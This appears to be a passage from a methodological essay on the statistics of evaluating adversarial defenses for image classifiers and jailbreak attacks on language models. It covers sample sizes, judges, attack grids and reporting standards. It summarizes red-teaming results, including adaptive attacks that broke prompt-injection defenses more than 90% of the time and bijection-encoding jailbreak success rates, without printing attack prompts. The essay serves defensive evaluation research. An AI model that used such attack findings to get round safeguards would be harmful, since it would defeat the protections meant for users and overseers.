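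DiffPure scored 70.64% ± 0.39 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The ± 0.39 cannot include variation from the choice of images, because every run used the same 512 images. The margin of error from sampling 512 images is 3.9 points, ten times as large.

Nie and colleagues checked their subset by running 25 earlier defenses on it and comparing the results with RobustBench's figures for the full test sets. They correctly concluded that most gaps (16 of 25) were below 1.5 points, and they also concluded that the relative performance of the methods did not change. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, however, 10 of 11 defenses scored higher on the subset, by up to 3.0 points, and the average gap over all 11 was 1.2 points. The subset was probably a little easier than the full set, and chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

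The second conclusion is not quite right. Among CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture, three pairs ranked in the opposite order on the subset. In one pair, the first defense scored 60.04% on the full test set and 62.11% on the subset, while the second scored 60.75% and 61.72%. All three pairs were less than one percentage point apart on the full test set, so the subset changed the order only of models with similar scores.

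DiffPure's lead over the best earlier defense without extra training data was 5.4 points, or about 28 images. With two independent samples of 512 images, the margin of error for the difference would be 5.7 points. But Nie and colleagues tested both defenses on the same images, so by McNemar's test the lead is significant if the two disagreed on fewer than about 200 of them. The lead on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier was only 3.0 points, or 16 images, and would be significant only if the defenses disagreed on fewer than about 65 images.

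The choice of attack made a much larger difference than the choice of images could have. The same DiffPure model had a robust accuracy of 89.58% against adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier, 85.42% against Square Attack, 81.40% against an adaptive attack that approximates the defense's gradients, and 70.64% against AutoAttack with gradients calculated through the whole defense. Running the first attack on all 10,000 test images would have given a precise figure that was at least 19 points too high, since 70.64% is itself only an upper bound.

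### Small sets of jailbreak requests

Jailbreak researchers have often used even smaller sets. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys 37 jailbreak papers and lists seven that used a 50-request subset of AdvBench, a common collection of 520 harmful requests. A success rate of 50% measured on 50 requests has a margin of error of 13.9 percentage points.

GuidedBench has 200 questions. To check whether that was enough, Huang and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 1,000 random sets of questions from their own results at each of several sizes and recorded how much the success rates varied. With 200 questions, the 95% intervals were 6.21 points wide on average, or about 3.1 points either way. The binomial formula gives 6.9 points either way for 200 questions at a 50% success rate.

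The binomial formula assumes all-or-nothing outcomes, while GuidedBench lists the items a harmful answer would contain and gives partial credit for each, and partial scores vary less. Success rates were also low, with the best method scoring only about 30%, and intervals narrow as rates approach zero. An average over methods therefore understates the uncertainty for the most successful ones.

Huang and colleagues state that jailbreak methods usually differ by more than 10 points and that their benchmark can detect such differences over 90% of the time. This probability of detecting a real difference, called power, is calculated from the average interval. For a 5-point gap, the same calculation gives a power of only about 60% if the comparison is unpaired.

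The MLCommons benchmark has 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. With 24 prompts, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of 20 percentage points, and a single answer changes the rate by more than 4 points. Maple and colleagues withhold each model's results for individual kinds of harm because they cannot attach adequate margins of error. The samples are small, and their automated judge also makes many mistakes, which a margin for sampling error would leave out.

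The published results include a rate for each kind of harm, pooled across all eight models. Without an attack, 1.56% of answers about violent crime were unsafe, which is three of the 192 answers that eight models gave to 24 prompts. If the answers were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 0.5% to 4.5%, but all eight models received the same prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

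### When more answers are not more evidence

Applying 11 attacks to each of 264 prompts would produce 2,904 attacked prompts per model, which looks like a large sample. But a prompt that is hard to break with one attack tends to be hard with another, so the results are correlated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends correcting for this with the design effect from survey statistics:

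effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 11 results per group (m) and a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same group (ρ), the design effect is 4, so 2,904 results carry about as much information as 726 independent ones. At the benchmark's overall unsafe rate of 18.65%, the margin of error for one model doubles from 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and evaluators can estimate the real one from their own results.

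Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to an answer more harmful than a reference refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't include the number of harmful answers. Users receive individual answers, and the share of those that are harmful can't be calculated from the number of prompts.

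### Comparing models that rarely fail

For models that seldom give harmful answers, even several hundred prompts say little about which is safer. Kaur calculates how many are needed to detect that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1%. For a power of 80% and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the usual formula is

n per model = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, this gives about 3,700 prompts per model, or about 4,700 for a two-sided test. HarmBench has 400 prompts. On average, the old model would fail on four of them and the new one on two. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. The power is 18.7%, so an evaluation with HarmBench would miss the improvement about four times out of five. The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts and a power of 59.3%.

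The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, as with images. In the best case, the new model fails only on prompts where the old one also fails, so every disagreement favors the new model and five disagreements are enough for significance. Getting at least five 80% of the time would still take about 1,350 prompts, more than three times the size of HarmBench.

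Showing that one model's harm rate is low takes far fewer prompts than comparing two low rates. A model with a harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of prompts. Ruling out a harm rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts without a failure, which is more than any of the eight collections could provide.

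These calculations treat prompts as random draws from the requests that matter, but benchmark prompts are not chosen that way. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were much more similar to one another than to the user queries. The benchmark prompts might still resemble what real attackers send, which would matter more here, but no large public collection of attackers' requests exists to check this against.

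### Choosing examples by difficulty

Evaluators can learn more from a small test by picking informative examples, but the measured rate then describes only those examples. MLCommons tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models. It kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, ranked them by how many models answered safely, and had two people pick 24 from the top 75 for each kind of harm. This selects prompts that most models handle well but that can still cause harm, which is sensible for testing what jailbreaks add, but the results are weak evidence of how often models fail on all 12,000.

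Every chosen prompt had an unsafe rate of at least 2 in 12, or 17%, during screening. The eight models in the benchmark gave unsafe answers to only 11.08% of the same prompts without an attack. Those eight models may be safer than the 12 used for screening, but some drop is likely anyway, because a prompt that drew two unsafe answers by luck also passes the screen. Maple and colleagues collected fresh answers for their baseline, so this luck does not distort the reported effect of the attacks.

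An evaluator can use difficulty to choose which images to test without biasing the result. Suppose a quick attack on all 10,000 test images breaks 4,000, which then need no further testing. The evaluator runs a slow, strong attack on a random 500 of the remaining 6,000, and the model stays correct on 450, or 90%. The estimated robust accuracy on the full set is 0.6 × 90% = 54%, with a margin of about 1.6 points. Running the slow attack on 500 images drawn from the whole set would leave a margin of 4.4 points. The gain in precision depends on how many images the quick attack breaks, but the estimate is unbiased either way because the 500 are a random sample of the images still in doubt.

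### Estimating robustness from the model's own scores

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) try to avoid attacking most images. They use the logit margin, the gap between a model's highest and second-highest class scores, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. If the images with small margins are also the ones that an attacker can cause the model to misclassify with a small change, researchers can use the margin in place of the attack.

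One way to estimate robust accuracy is to attack a random 500 of 10,000 test images and find the logit margin that best separates the robust images from the breakable ones. The estimate is the number of all 10,000 images that the model classifies correctly with a larger margin. The method depends on how well the ordering of images by logit margin agrees with their ordering by robustness. Kendall's rank correlation measures this agreement, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In the main tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of 32 models, and accurate estimates were reported for such models. For the other two it was 0.28 and 0.43, and the estimates were poor.

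Ngnawé and colleagues report that with 300 attacked images, their method's average error was already below 2 points for most models. Reporting the robust accuracy of 300 random images would be off by about 2.3 points on average if the true figure were 60%, so the method saves less than it first appears to. Part of its error comes from using a different attack from the leaderboard they compare with, so it may be somewhat more accurate than this comparison suggests.

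The two failures involve models from work on training methods that deliberately push class boundaries away from the images. This training may have disrupted the usual link between scores and distances, so an evaluator cannot assume that the link holds for a new defense that works in an unfamiliar way.

Correcting the scores' estimate with a random sample of attacked images makes the shortcut safer. Suppose the logit margin marks 62% of all 10,000 images as robust. In a sample of 500, it marks 300 as robust, but the model classifies only 290 of the 500 correctly under attack. The scores overestimate robust accuracy by 2 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 60%. If the scores and the attack disagree on 40 of the 500 images, the margin of error is 2.5 points, compared with 4.3 for the attacked images alone. If they disagree on many more, the margin of error grows, which shows that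 the scores are of little use. The correction works only if the evaluator sets the cutoff beforehand on other images and uses a strong attack on the 500.

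## Does fuller reporting remove cherry-picking or only move it?

Fuller reporting removes some opportunities for cherry-picking and moves others. Authors who publish a whole security curve can no longer pick the perturbation size that suits their defense, and publishing a whole grid of settings keeps them from reporting only the best one. But they still choose the norm, the attacks and how to summarize the results, and each of these choices can change the conclusion as much as the perturbation size can.

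### Which choices remain open?

| Choice | Still open after a full curve or grid? | How much it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size | No, within the range of the curve | Adversarial training beat the robust loss by 5 points at 1/255 and lost by 19 at 8/255 |
| Best setting | No, among the settings in the grid | Bijection learning had a best success rate of 81% and a mean of 15.9% |
| Stopping point | No, up to the end of the budget curve | TAP led Best-of-N after 5 calls and trailed it after 100 |
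| Norm | Yes | Model C6 ranked 1st under ℓ∞ and 16th under ℓ2 |
| Range of the curve | Yes | Ending the range at 6 instead of 12 reversed the order of models P and Q |
| Horizontal axis | Yes | ReNeLLM needed fewer target calls than PAIR, but more attacker-model calls |
| Attacks in the grid | Yes | Adaptive attacks raised success against Spotlighting from as low as 1% to over 95% |
| Judge | Yes | The translation attack scored 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another |
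| Test examples | Yes | On a 512-image subset, 10 of 11 defenses scored higher than on the full test set |
| Summary | Yes | The average certified radius favored a model that was worse at small radii |

Readers can notice some of these choices. If a paper shows curves only for ℓ∞, readers can see that the other norms are missing. The authors may have left them out because they followed the standard benchmarks. Scionis and colleagues point out that these benchmarks do not cover changes to a small number of values. But readers cannot see an attack that the authors ran and left out, or a judge that they replaced after looking at its results.

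### How the summary affects what an author can gain

Authors who want a defense to look robust can add weak attacks to the grid or leave out a strong one. Leaving out a strong attack can help them under any of the usual summaries. Adding weak attacks helps only if they report a mean or median, as in the example with ten images, because an extra attack can lower the pooled worst case but never raise it.

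DiffPure's robust accuracy was 89.58%, 85.42% and 81.40% under three attacks and 70.64% under AutoAttack, which shows the size of the effect. Calculating the pooled worst case would require results for each image, so the table uses the lowest accuracy under any single attack.

| Attacks in the grid | Lowest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 70.6% | 81.8% | 83.4% |
| All four, plus two more that also leave 89.58% | 70.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% |
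| Without AutoAttack | 81.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |

The two extra attacks raise the median by four points but leave the lowest figure unchanged. Without AutoAttack, the lowest figure rises by almost 11 points, and a reader who saw only the other three results could not tell. Pooling therefore stops authors from raising the reported figure by adding weak attacks to a grid, but the pooled figure still depends heavily on whether they included the strongest one.

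Researchers who propose a new attack have the opposite incentive. They can raise Union Coverage (the share of requests that at least one setting breaks) by adding settings, and they can make the attack look more consistent by leaving out settings that rarely work.

### One grid reported in four ways

The bijection results for Mistral-7B in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* show how much depends on which settings a grid includes.

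In the strongest row of the grid, where the code leaves every letter unchanged, the success rates are 81%, 80%, 51%, 70%, 63% and 49%, with a mean of 65.7%. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) for these six is (81 − 65.7)/81 = 0.19, compared with 0.80 for all 36 settings in the grid.

| Settings included | Number | Best | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
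| All letters unchanged | 6 | 81% | 65.7% | 0.19 | 95% |
| One example | 6 | 81% | 31.3% | 0.61 | 96% |
| At least some letters encoded | 30 | 28% | 6.0% | 0.79 | Not published |

Authors could defend any of these grids. They might leave out the weaker rows because a competent attacker would soon stop using them, or fix the number of examples at one to keep prompts short. Someone who wants to know whether the code itself works should leave out the row with no encoding, which lowers the best success rate from 81% to 28%.

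More extreme values are easy to produce. A grid with only the two best settings has a VSM of 0.006, and expanding the full grid with 36 settings that never succeed would raise its VSM to 0.90. *Making Uncertainty Visible* describes the same two dangers in social science, where many questionable specifications can make a solid result look fragile, and many nearly identical ones can hide a result's fragility.

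Union Coverage varies much less across the three grids that include the strongest row, from 95% to 100%, even though the full grid gives the attacker six times as many attempts as either small grid.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ask authors to list the settings they tested and say how they weighted each one in the mean. This lets readers see how each team built its grid, but it doesn't make two papers' VSMs comparable. Two teams could test the same attack on the same model, report the same best result of 81%, and publish VSMs of 0.80 and 0.19.

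Maple and colleagues think the strongest objection to their proposal is that the best success rate is the right figure to report, because it shows what an attacker can achieve. They agree that papers should keep reporting it, but reply that it leaves out requests on which the attack succeeds only under other settings. This is a good argument for Union Coverage but a weaker one for the VSM. The VSM mostly measures how hard it is to find a good setting, so a high VSM should not reassure a model's developer much once someone has published the best one.

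### What can a grid of existing attacks miss?

A grid can include every published attack and still make a defense look more robust than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defense, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while an adapted search succeeded 96% of the time.

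These attacks used existing methods. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the approach they thought most likely to work from four kinds: using the model's gradients, training a language model to attack, searching through many variations of a prompt, and asking people to break the defense. The automated methods repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. A grid may therefore include the right method but miss the successful attack if the evaluators used default settings or stopped too early.

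Adding more existing attacks may not reveal that a defense is weak. Suppose that 50 known attacks together succeed on 5% of cases, and another 50 raise this to only 6%. The pooled success rate seems to be leveling off, but possibly only because the developers trained the defense on similar attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that several defenses trained on known attacks failed against new ones, and that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

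They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, people succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The 100% combines the results of many people, so a typical person might not beat the search. But the search alone would have missed successful attacks in almost a third of cases.

Judge errors are unlikely to explain these results, because Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. But the success rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks and attacks varied. The study also assumed attackers with ample computing power and did not measure how much effort each defense requires of them. A defense that eventually fails can still stop casual attackers, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge for filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs. A budget curve for an adaptive attack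 would show how much protection such a defense still provides.

### Criticisms of multiverse analysis

Social scientists have argued about which analyses belong in a multiverse since soon after the method appeared. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that researchers often treat options as equally good without checking. Five decisions with two options each, for example, produce 32 specifications. If one option is better in every decision, only one of the 32 uses the better option throughout. With three options each, it is one in 243. The median then mainly reflects analyses that researchers should not have run.

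They recommend sorting decisions by what researchers know about the options. The same approach would work for attacks.

| What researchers know | What to do | Example from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The options are equivalent | Include them in one multiverse | Different random starting points for PGD |
| One option is better | Use the better one | A corrected attack instead of a version with a known bug |
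| It is unclear whether one is better | Analyze them separately | Two judges that disagree and that no one has checked against human labels |

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the problem with simulated data on 300 people from an imaginary study of inflammation and depression. They built in a direct effect of 0.20 on a standardized scale and ran 1,216 specifications, combining 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for extreme values. The median estimate was 0.01. Only 27% of the estimates were significant, and some of those had the wrong sign.

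Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only the options they could justify, which left one major uncertainty about whether to control for fatigue. If inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, controlling for it distorts the estimate. If inflammation causes depression partly through fatigue, isolating the direct effect requires controlling for it. They therefore ran a separate set of six specifications for each possibility.

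The six specifications without fatigue were all significant, with a median estimate of 0.15, which is close to the true effect given that the simulated blood tests measured inflammation imperfectly. The six with fatigue had a median of −0.02, and none was significant. The first set was right because the simulated inflammation and depression both caused fatigue. Researchers with real data would not know this, and they could not learn it from the data in this example. Careful selection removed the useless specifications but left two sets with conflicting results.

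There was a similar dispute in political science. In *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* (2025), Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 396,360,216 regressions on the growth of welfare states alone, combining 262,143 sets of control variables with 1,512 combinations of other choices, such as which countries and years to include. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg objected that unjustified models can greatly overstate uncertainty and hide robust findings, and she preferred a few thoughtful models to billions of regressions, according to her department's summary, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (LMU Munich, 2025).

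Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answer that experts disagree about which models are justified. Experts use competing measures of democracy, for instance, and test the same theory on different groups of countries. If researchers remove all but one side's models before they start, they may assume away the disagreement they set out to study. Ganslmeier and Vlandas add that more than 65% of the estimates in Auspurg's own smaller set were not significant. An estimate can miss significance through imprecision without contradicting the others, so that figure is weaker evidence than it seems. But their question of who decides what is justified also applies to attack grids.

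Two multiverses can support conflicting conclusions from the same data. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, describes a specification curve by Orben and Przybylski that found only a small association between teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of the choices, made their own curve from the same three datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

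Del Giudice and Gangestad had criticized the first curve for measuring well-being with more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. One full questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, where 1 means no random error. They estimated the reliability of a single item at about 0.14. Unreliable measures tend to make a real association look smaller.

Rohrer and colleagues also warn that authors could leave out a whole multiverse if it doesn't support their conclusion. Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that authors must justify each decision with evidence or theory to prevent cherry-picking. Rohrer and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because researchers often don't know whether two options are equivalent and could decide after seeing which answer helps them. They still value the multiverse as a reminder that any analysis could have been different, but advise against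 taking it too seriously.

Some of these criticisms matter less for attack grids, since weak attacks do not affect a pooled worst case. An invalid attack is more dangerous because it can lower the pooled figure. If a programming mistake lets one attack exceed ε, every image it breaks counts against the model, even if all the other attacks work correctly. Anyone who has the original and altered images can check whether the changes exceed ε, but false successes against a language model are harder to find because someone has to read the answers.

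### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy closes all the remaining choices.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public standard | Authors choosing ε, attacks and test images | Weaknesses that the standard attacks miss | Developers can design defenses to pass it |
| Preregistered grid | Authors changing the grid after seeing results | A grid that was weak from the start | Planning, and less freedom to respond to surprises |
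| Shared attack pool | Each paper assembling its own attacks | Attacks and norms outside the pool | Computation and maintenance |
| Outside testers | Authors going easy on their own defense | Differences in testers' skill and effort | Money and access to the defense |
| Results for each example | Authors controlling the summary | Attacks and examples that were never reported | Little computation, but possible misuse |

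A fixed standard also brings the same weaknesses to every evaluation that uses it. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack does not show how close its result is to the worst case and cannot make use of a larger budget. It can also miss serious weaknesses in a defense, as the adaptive attack on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" showed.

Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers preregister a whole specification curve, publicly committing to every analysis in it before seeing the results. They expect specification curves to help debates about which analyses are valid, but not to end them. When two researchers list similar analyses but report different results, the likely reason is selective reporting. Different lists mean that they disagree about which analyses are valid.

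Evaluators cannot fully preregister an adaptive attack, because they design it in response to what they learn about the defense. They could still preregister a minimum grid of attacks and add more later. If they report the worst case pooled over all attacks, the additions cannot make the defense look better. Adding settings later would be risky in a paper that promotes an attack, because each new setting can increase the reported success.

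A preregistered definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Everyone could apply this rule the same way, but it wouldn't measure safety. Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals matter, what the attacker may do, and how to combine the results of individual attempts.

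Scionis and colleagues fix many of the smaller choices in their shared attack pool. They use a fixed set of images, set the random seeds in advance, and run nearly all the existing attacks with default parameters. This makes it harder for authors to rerun an attack until they like the result. But default parameters may be poorly suited to some defenses, and whoever maintains the pool still decides which attacks to include.

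Outside testers have a different incentive because they gain recognition by breaking a defense. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers how the defense works. They advise academic researchers to spend time attacking their own defense by hand and to release code that makes it easy for others to try. But large-scale human testing is expensive, and weak testers failing to break a defense is not strong evidence that it is robust.

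Of these remedies, publishing the result for each example probably gives readers the most for the least effort. For the bijection grid, this would be a small file with 3,600 yes-or-no entries per model. Readers could then calculate the missing Union Coverage for the 30 settings that encode some letters, or leave out any setting they considered invalid. For image classifiers, a list of distances for each attack would let readers pool the attacks and redraw the curve over any range.

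Readers cannot check the judge's verdicts from a yes-or-no table, because they need to see the model's answers. Publishing successful jailbreaks could help attackers, so authors may have to restrict access to the answers or let independent reviewers read a sample.

### The case for one fixed threshold

Researchers who propose a defense can have more room to cherry-pick when they report a curve than when they report a single public figure at a threshold someone else has set. On RobustBench, they do not choose ε, the attacks or the test images. If they draw their own curve, they may choose where it ends and which measure of its area to report.

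Using the same threshold for years lets researchers compare new defenses with old ones. Testing at one threshold also requires less computation than a curve, and comparing two defenses takes one significance test instead of one for each perturbation size. For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, a single threshold gives nearly the same ranking as the whole curve.

The drawback of a public threshold is that developers can train for it. Robust accuracy may then drop sharply just beyond the threshold, and only the rest of the curve would show this. Rohrer and colleagues suggest a compromise for social science: researchers can choose one sensible main analysis and put the multiverse in a supplement. A paper on a defense could similarly lead with robust accuracy at the public threshold and provide the full curve and grid as a check. This works only if researchers choose the main result to report before they see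 the curve.

### What should a report contain?

A report on a defense should include:

- the norm or permitted changes, the test examples, the judge and the main summary, with a note of which the authors chose before seeing results;
- every attack they tried, including those they dropped, with its software version, parameters and budget;
- at least one serious attempt to break this particular defense, with the time and computation spent on it;
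- the full curve, with any public threshold marked;
- the pooled worst case, and each attack's separate result;
- margins of error, and the judge's error rates on a sample that people have labeled;
- the result for every example under every attack setting.
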